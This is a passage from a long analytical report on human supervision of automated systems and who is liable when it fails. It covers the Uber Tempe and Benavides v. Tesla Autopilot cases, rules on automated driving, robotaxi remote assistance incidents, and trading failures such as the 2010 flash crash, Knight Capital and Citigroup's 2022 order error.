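Having a human supervisor also avoids the problem that software cannot commit a tort. If the family had sued for negligent supervision, the underlying wrong would have been Vasquez's own failure to watch the road, which is a very ordinary kind of carelessness.

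Proving what Uber knew would have been harder, because it had nothing on record against Vasquez. The family would have answered that Uber hadn't looked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest, so it knew drivers were tempted to use their phones. Automation complacency was also well documented by then. When the danger comes more from the job than from the individual, one employee's clean record does little to excuse the employer, especially if nobody has checked the recordings.

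Whether the family could prove causation would have depended partly on which precaution they said Uber should have taken. Reviewing old recordings would have helped only if Vasquez had used her phone on earlier trips, which the NTSB's report does not establish. A colleague in the passenger seat or a chime could have got her attention that night whether or not she had used her phone before. The family could have shown that both were practical, since Uber had used two-person crews until a few months earlier.

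Some of the best evidence would have been inadmissible. Federal law bars parties from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil claim for damages from the accident, so the family would have had to prove the same facts through documents and witnesses. American courts also generally refuse to treat safety improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from making them.

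The family probably didn't need the supervision claim, because Vasquez was careless while doing her job and Uber would most likely have been vicariously liable for that. A claim about Uber's own conduct might still have been worth adding, since it could support punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The family and Uber settled, so no court ruled on any of these questions, even though the case is the clearest example of negligent supervision of an automated car.

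### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, puts the speed at 65 and reports that Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

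McGee told the court he had thought Autopilot "would assist me should I have a failure", according to *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*. Victor and colleagues inferred a similar mistaken expectation in drivers who watched an obstacle and hit it, although McGee was not watching.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla as the car's maker. Tesla did not employ McGee and was not using the car in its own activity. As a private motorist, McGee was both deployer and supervisor for the purposes of negligence law. The jury had to decide whether Tesla had sold a defective product.

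Before trial, the court threw out the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, the latter because Tesla did not owe the victims the necessary duty, according to the defence law firm WSHB. The claims of design defect and failure to warn remained. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and was among those suing. Benavides was the first such trial in which the victim was outside the car, a situation where blaming the driver is less persuasive.

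According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the design claim was mainly that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and that its system for keeping drivers attentive was inadequate. The victims' lawyers also argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla replied that the car was not defective, that it had no further duty to warn, and that McGee alone caused the crash. It stressed that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

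On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The Express Tribune (2025), carrying a Reuters report, gives the amounts:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent of that | About $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | About $243 million |

McGee was not a defendant in the trial, so the judgment does not make him pay his share, about $86 million. If he had been making deliveries for a company, the company could not have relied on that split in the same way, because the victims could have sought his share from it through vicarious liability. In Tempe, Uber both developed the software and employed the driver, so it would have had little to gain by shifting blame from one to the other.

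### The appeal

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to the electric vehicle news site Electrek (2026). After losing, it asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In that motion, Tesla repeated its claim that the driver alone caused the crash. It also argued that references to Elon Musk's statements had misled the jury, according to *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025).

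In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). She had already sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' side did not exist.

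Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla, lists the case as pending. It wants the court to reject what it considers a new duty to fit "non-standard automotive features". This is the main issue for driver monitoring, because if most of the industry monitors drivers badly, a rule that protected standard features would also protect bad monitoring.

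The other arguments are mostly about punishment. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved. Someone with a minor role in a crash can still have behaved very badly. It is for the appeal court to consider whether Tesla did.

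Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also filed a brief supporting Tesla, described in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They ask the court to reverse the verdict, order a new trial or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times the net compensation. If "net" means Tesla's own $42.6 million share, the limit would be about $128 million and the total award would fall to roughly $170 million. If it means the full $129 million in compensation, the limit would be $387 million and the award could stand.

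### What a maker can expect of a driver

The verdict was about a defective product, so it does not directly establish how a deployer should supervise staff. But it shows that a jury can put most of the blame on the supervisor and still find the company that relied on the supervisor liable. Tesla had a duty to design for drivers who predictably stop watching the road, even though McGee was responsible for watching it.

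A carmaker can decide where its software will switch on, how the car checks the driver's attention, and what happens to a driver who keeps ignoring warnings. These are some of the decisions Uber made about its safety drivers. Controlling them gives a carmaker some supervisory power over its customers, even though it cannot discipline them or put a colleague in the passenger seat.

The jury did not have to explain its verdict in writing, so observers can only infer which criticisms of Autopilot it accepted. The verdict does not bind other courts and may be overturned on appeal. Still, other carmakers and their insurers can see that Tesla's defense, that the driver was responsible, cost it $183 million more than the settlement it turned down.

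### Rules that let the driver look away

Vasquez and McGee both had a duty to watch the road up to the moment of their crashes. Some newer rules lift that duty while the car is driving itself.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature that steers and controls speed within a lane. According to the United Nations treaty record, it took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, not including the United States. The system drives "instead of the driver" and must manage all situations, including failures, according to the text on the car-industry site MarkLines. When the driver has to take over, the system issues a transition demand and the car's screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving.

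If the driver does not respond, the car must stop itself, but it may not begin to do so until at least ten seconds after the demand, unless there is a severe fault. The system was originally limited to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. At that speed, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds.

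Ten seconds is generous by the standards of the takeover experiments, though some drivers took longer when they weren't hurried. But it doesn't help when a lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead. When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system, not the driver, to carry out the emergency manoeuvre, a job Uber had left to Vasquez.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to drive but is not driving because an authorised self-driving feature is on. That person is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The immunity ends if the car issues a transition demand and the person fails to take over in the time allowed. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and the immunity does not cover deliberate interference with the system.

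The immunity covers criminal offences only. An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation and generally makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to prove that someone supervised the car badly. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the courts have yet to test any of this.

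### Do these rules admit that supervision fails?

There is a good case that legislators doubted people could reliably catch a fast car's mistakes. Under the British Act, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Lawmakers could have required a person to keep watch as an extra safeguard, but instead they required a car that is safe without one. The UN regulation likewise has the machine handle sudden emergencies and leaves the person only handovers that can wait. Legislators would have had less reason to divide the work this way if they had trusted human supervision.

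But the same lawmakers require people to supervise less capable cars. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance says that such systems do not completely take over the driving, "thus the responsibility remains with the driver". Those cars travel on the same motorways at the same speeds. Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have escaped responsibility under the newer rules, because Uber's test car needed someone to monitor it and Autopilot is a Level 2 system.

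In these rules, lawmakers concede only that a person whom the law allows to stop watching cannot be the safeguard against a sudden hazard. This is almost true by definition, and a lawmaker could accept it while believing that attentive drivers supervise perfectly well. The evidence that they often don't comes from the experiments and the crash records, and regulators have responded in Level 2 rules mainly by requiring better attention monitoring.

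Carmakers therefore have an odd incentive to sell a system as Level 2 rather than Level 3. A Level 3 car must handle emergencies and give its driver time to take over. If the carmaker sells a similar system as Level 2, the driver must handle emergencies, with no guaranteed warning. The Key Largo verdict, if it survives, would make selling systems as Level 2 more expensive.

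## Remote staff for driverless vehicles

Robotaxis have no driver whose attention could lapse. The companies that run them still employ people in distant offices to help the cars when something unusual happens. These people can respond to a car's requests for guidance, talk to passengers and call an ambulance, but most collisions develop too fast for them to prevent.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

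In remote driving, a person in an office steers, accelerates and brakes while watching video from the car. In remote assistance, a person only answers the car's requests, and the software remains responsible for avoiding collisions.

Network delay is a much bigger problem for a remote driver because the driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the command to brake then takes time to reach the vehicle.

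*distance before braking = speed × (delay to the office + reaction time + delay back)*

A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 13.9 metres every second, so if a driver in the car takes one second to react, it travels about 14 metres before braking starts. With a remote driver who reacts just as fast, the car travels 18 metres if the signal is delayed by 0.15 seconds each way, and 21 metres if the delay is 0.25 seconds each way.

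A remote assistant's advice can also be out of date when it arrives, but the software is supposed to check it against sensor data. If no advice arrives, the vehicle should handle the situation without it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a driverless truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request went unanswered.

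### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. The table combines the companies' letters with later answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office.

| Company | Usual delay, one way | Worst case | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from US offices, 250 ms from abroad | Not given | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for clearing a traffic lane |
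| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the office, 80 ms back | Not given | No |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | No |

The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They acknowledge that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance, and no federal standard exists. They also criticise Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, where the distance adds to the delay. Waymo wrote in its letter that a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average. An extra tenth of a second each way adds little to that, and in an emergency the main obstacle is the overall reply time.

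Every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) provides the best staffing figures, with about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule.

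Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent rules out people secretly driving the cars, since nobody can drive 43 at once. It doesn't show that requests for help are rare, though Human Progress takes it as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of staff time a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week, so that is about 106 seconds per ride. Staff could help for half a minute on every ride and still be idle most of the time.

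In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, then owned by General Motors, said that staff were assisting Cruise's cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At that rate, one person could in theory serve 25 to 50 cars, provided that no two ever needed help at the same moment.

### One person and 43 cars

Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously. They wait in a pool, and the system assigns them requests. This is probably sensible, because watching would achieve very little. If an agent looked at 43 video feeds in turn, for two seconds each, a full round would take 86 seconds. If one car developed a fault that needed a response within five seconds, the agent would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing that car in time, and would still have to understand the problem and act.

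An alarm shows the agent where to look but doesn't give them a driver's sense of what has just happened on that street. Even people sitting in the car take more than two seconds on average to take over in an emergency. Waymo accepts this limit in its letter, writing that its requests to agents "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance", which it leaves to the software.

Remote staff can do more for a car that has already stopped, unless many cars stop at once. If all 43 asked for help at the same time and each request took 30 seconds, the last car would wait 21 minutes. Something like this happened in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes many robotaxis standing still in busy streets and attributes this to Waymo's reliance on an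 internet connection. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm, and that the blackout produced a backlog of these requests. A company that staffs for an average evening will have too few people during a citywide failure.

### Seven seconds in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath.

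Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane. Braking now would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
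| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to live video and sound, with the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and starts to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

No remote worker could have prevented the first impact. The dragging began a twentieth of a second after the Cruise car stopped, before the remote agents in Arizona had any images. According to Fortune (2024), the agents first received a three-second video, and Cruise's investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. Even if they had connected five seconds after the impact, had a stop button and reacted as fast as an average driver in an urgent takeover, their command would have reached the car more than seven seconds after the impact, when it was already slowing down.

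Human oversight could have been useful here. Koopman argues that after a probable collision with a pedestrian, the car should have required at least an override from remote staff before moving again. The same staff could then have taken as long as they needed to review the video before deciding whether to let the car move. They lacked time only because Cruise had programmed the car to pull over without waiting for them.

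For a negligence claim, the argument that Cruise should have required approval before the car moved again is much better than the argument that the agents should have been quicker. The requirement would have led to some blocked traffic after a collision. Cruise wrote the software and ran the fleet, so it could not have blamed a separate developer for leaving the requirement out, though it could have asked a court to put much of the responsibility on the Nissan's driver.

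Cruise also failed to pass on information about the dragging, although people had plenty of time to do so. The remote team seems to have known about it almost immediately, but the crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then did not volunteer the information to regulators, and California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October.

Waymo's letter describes a design uncomfortably similar to Cruise's. An alert should reach staff about 100 milliseconds after a collision, but the car pulls over "with or without this confirmation". The letter does not explain how the software handles a collision in which someone may be under the car.

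The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from between stationary vehicles. The Waymo, which had been travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact. It stayed there until an agent in Michigan, who had called 911, directed it to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

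### A wrong answer with time to spare

Eleven days earlier, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, had stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but an agent answered "No", and the car drove past without injuring anyone.

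The car was stationary and could have waited, so the mistake did not happen because the car acted too fast for the agent. The agent had the authority to keep it there and presumably could see the bus, but still got the answer wrong. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so a person added to the decision may not know or follow the rule.

The senator's office questions whether the agent held a US driving licence. The lack of one seems an unlikely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the agents without US licences work abroad. The office's stronger objection is that all seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but this software followed it. A car can reject a suggested path if a cyclist is in the way, but it has less basis for rejecting an agent's answer to a query triggered by its own software's uncertainty.

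If a child had stepped out and been injured, the family would have had an easier claim than most people harmed by automated systems, because a human agent made a careless mistake at work. If the agent was Waymo's employee, Waymo would probably be vicariously liable. Waymo oversees its Philippine agents through outside vendors, however, and American companies are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors, so a mistake by one of those agents could lead to a dispute over how much control Waymo had over the work.

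Another weakness of remote assistance is that the car has to request it. Software that fails to recognise a hazard may never ask for help, and hiring more agents would not fix that. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three of its cars had driven into a closed construction area on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic. Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles after similar incidents in the spring. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it has since recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

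### Tesla's remote drivers

Of the seven companies, only Tesla acknowledged letting remote staff drive its vehicles in service. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. A remote operator can take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph.

By October 2026, Tesla had reported five robotaxi crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes one in Austin in July 2025, in which the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In August 2026, operators hit a parked SUV in Dallas at 0.4 miles an hour and a dumpster in an Austin alley at about 1 mile an hour.

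Companies file crash reports only about crashes, so every remote takeover in Tesla's reports ended in a collision, a point Lambert stresses. Tesla has not disclosed how many takeovers ended safely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) contrasts Tesla's reports with more than 2,700 from Waymo and Zoox, none of which describes a remote driver. That comparison means little, because crash reports leave out takeovers that ended safely, and Waymo and Zoox say they don't use remote drivers.

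The crashes still show the limits of the job. At 0.4 miles an hour, a car moves 9 centimetres in half a second, so network delay alone is a poor explanation for hitting a parked SUV. The operator was trying to move the car out from between that SUV and a concrete mixer, and judging a gap of a few centimetres through cameras is probably difficult at any speed. Tesla's speed cap limits the damage from such mistakes, but it also means that remote driving can't help a car in trouble at 40 miles an hour.

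These are legally the simplest cases because a person was driving, but the records can obscure this. According to Motorhead, Tesla listed its automated system as "verified engaged" in its reports of all five crashes, and two of the reports mentioned the remote operator only in the narrative. An injured person would need the session logs, which Tesla says it keeps.

### Germany, Britain and California

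German law has defined the duties of a driverless vehicle's remote supervisor since 2021. The Road Traffic Act requires such a vehicle to have a "technical supervision", its term for a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also switch the vehicle off when it signals the need, and contact the passengers after an emergency stop.

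The Act expressly does not require the supervisor to watch the car all the time. The car must be able to avoid accidents by itself, refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and stop safely if the connection fails. It must also signal that a decision is needed early enough for the supervisor to make it, so German law makes decision time a technical requirement for the vehicle. The vehicle's keeper, usually the deployer, must make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties. The keeper is also strictly liable for most injuries the vehicle causes, up to a statutory limit, so a victim rarely has to prove bad supervision.

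Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company licensed as an operator will have to take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with no user-in-charge in the car. Regulations will set the details. The Act does not treat a car as driving itself while someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, so an operator could not make up for a weak driving system by promising that remote staff would take over.

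California regulates driverless vehicles through permits. Its testing rules have long required a communication link between the car and a suitably trained remote operator. Since July 2026, a state law has also required companies to let emergency crews speak to a remote human through the car, and to direct their fleets out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit even if no one has been hurt, as it did with Waymo's in November.

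| | What people must do | What the law leaves to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Approve or refuse manoeuvres, switch the car off on a signal, contact passengers | Driving, avoiding accidents, refusing dangerous instructions, stopping safely |
| Britain | Detect problems during a journey and respond to them, as a licensed company | Driving safely and legally with nobody poised to intervene |
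| California | Answer passengers and emergency crews, redirect the fleet within two minutes | Driving, and stopping safely after a failure |

People can perform nearly all the duties in the middle column, because the car has stopped or the deadline is in minutes. The doubtful ones are the British duty to detect problems and the German duty to switch off a moving car. A company with one agent for every 43 cars would have to rely on automatic alarms to detect problems, and if an alarm failed to go off, the legal claim would be about how the company had chosen and tested it. A person can switch off a moving car only if the car's warning comes early enough.

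## What people can and cannot catch in automated trading

People who supervise trading software cannot check every order, so they depend on alarms, as Waymo's remote agents do. But two of the best-documented failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, developed over minutes, and staff at both firms had chances to prevent or stop them.

### Races won by millionths of a second

The prices of many investments move together. When futures on the main American share index jump in Chicago, offers to sell related shares elsewhere are briefly too cheap. This starts a latency race, in which fast trading firms try to buy at the old prices before the firms that posted those offers can cancel them. They all have the same public information, so the fastest firm wins. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so one firm wins even when several react at almost the same moment.

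Ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late, because those orders have no effect on the market. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares over 43 trading days in 2015. These roughly 2.2 billion messages include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The paper counts a race when at least two participants tried to buy, sell or cancel in the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

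The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most commonly, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Chance can't explain so many races, because the researchers would have expected fewer than four such near-coincidences per share per day if messages had arrived at random. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares.

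A person takes about 200,000 microseconds to press a button when a light comes on, which is at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin in a trading race, so nobody can supervise a race while it is happening. Stopping one order would save almost nothing anyway, because the average race is worth only about £2. But there are so many races that Aquilina and colleagues estimate about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. They suggest changing how exchanges work, for example by collecting orders into frequent auctions, so that arriving a few microseconds early no longer helps.

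### Crashes that end in under a second

Some price movements are large enough to worry a supervisor but end before the supervisor can understand them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Neil Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices between 2006 and 2011 for extreme moves lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times without ticking up and falling by more than 0.8 per cent, and a spike as the equivalent rise. They found 18,520 of these events, or between 12 and 15 every trading day across the market.

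Johnson and colleagues argue that the market behaves differently at the shortest time scales. They found that crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds were frequent, and attribute this to an "all-machine phase" in which programs react to one another and people are too slow to take part.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame the market's rules instead. They examined every such crash in the four most volatile months of roughly the same period. American shares trade on many exchanges, and a regulation protects only the best price on each one. A trader can send an "intermarket sweep order", which an exchange carries out at once without checking prices elsewhere, because the sender has taken responsibility for doing that. A large order can use up the best price on one exchange and continue at much worse prices,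 even if another exchange has better offers just behind its own best price. On this account, one such order is enough to cause a crash.

The evidence about sweep orders seems more direct, since the duration of a crash is weak evidence of what started it. But four unusually volatile months may not be typical, and both explanations could be partly right. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared several years of American data and found that liquidity, meaning how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price, plays the dominant role. This fits either theory, because any sudden burst of selling moves the price further when few buyers are waiting.

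The dispute matters much more to the people who write the rules for exchanges than to a supervisor. In 650 milliseconds a person can press a key, but can't find out whether a fall in price was caused by real news, someone else's mistake or their own firm's software.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staff released the findings on 30 September that year, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings at length.

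At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands, it would try to sell 1,800, and if frightened traders pushed the volume up to 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000. The program therefore sold faster when trading increased, even if trading had increased because prices were collapsing.

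By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. At that point an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. It is designed to detect chains of "stop orders" (instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level), in which one sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does each morning, and prices stabilised and began to rise.

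CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the automatic five-second pause gave traders the chance to supply "much needed liquidity". It has an obvious interest in saying so, and the timing alone doesn't prove it, but the explanation is plausible because the pause interrupted the chain of forced sales and the auction gathered the available buyers. Five seconds is about enough for a person to notice that trading has stopped, so much of the benefit probably came from software adjusting its orders.

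The pause applied only to the futures. Some individual shares and funds kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders in the E-mini did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Together with the other short-term middlemen, these traders never held a net position of more than about 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund company wanted to sell. A supervisor at one of those firms might have seen nothing wrong with its software. The mutual fund company was better placed to act, because its staff could have set a minimum price in the program beforehand and had 13 minutes to pause it.

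### The server that Knight missed

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its main systems, SMARS, split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders to send to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the disaster to a function in SMARS called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers.

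Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it from sending child orders once a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would send orders without stopping.

In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors, due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

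From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, some early orders triggered automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Anyone who read the first emails and recognised Power Peg as a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier would have had nearly an hour and a half to investigate before trading began.

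### Forty-five minutes of unwanted trades

At 9:30 the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

Senior staff at Knight noticed almost immediately that large positions were building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to customers' orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The screen staff were watching did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from.

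Knight's technology team searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This was reasonable, since undoing the latest change often fixes a new fault. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors traded at distorted prices, and some gained while others lost. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

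Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. It found that Knight did not adequately check the orders leaving SMARS against those entering it, and had no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. The SEC thought a written requirement for a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the episode.

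The SEC also found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted service to customers, and a technician may hesitate to do that on their own authority.

Two other findings count against Knight. It already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so they were neither new to the firm nor impractical. And in October 2011, one of its desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend drill, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A claimant in a negligence case would use the earlier loss to show that Knight should have known of the risk.

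### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of an index priced at about $7,684 each, or $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

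Bad luck helped to hide the error. A tool that the trader could have used to build the basket was unavailable. A price feed was also down, so the field the trader used to check the total multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of the real price. It showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader dismissed the rest, which were soft blocks, all at once without reading to the end. A final box gave the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

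| Stage | Value of the shares |
|---|---|
| Trader means to sell | $58 million |
| Trader creates by mistake | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop | $248 billion |
| Trader confirms and routes to the trading system | $196 billion |
| Trading system rejects on arrival | $7 billion |
| Algorithm receives, to sell over the rest of the day | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend during trading | $163 billion |
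| Firm sells before the trader cancels | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but they applied to each company's shares separately, and no hard block limited the basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had introduced such a block in 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled the entire order.

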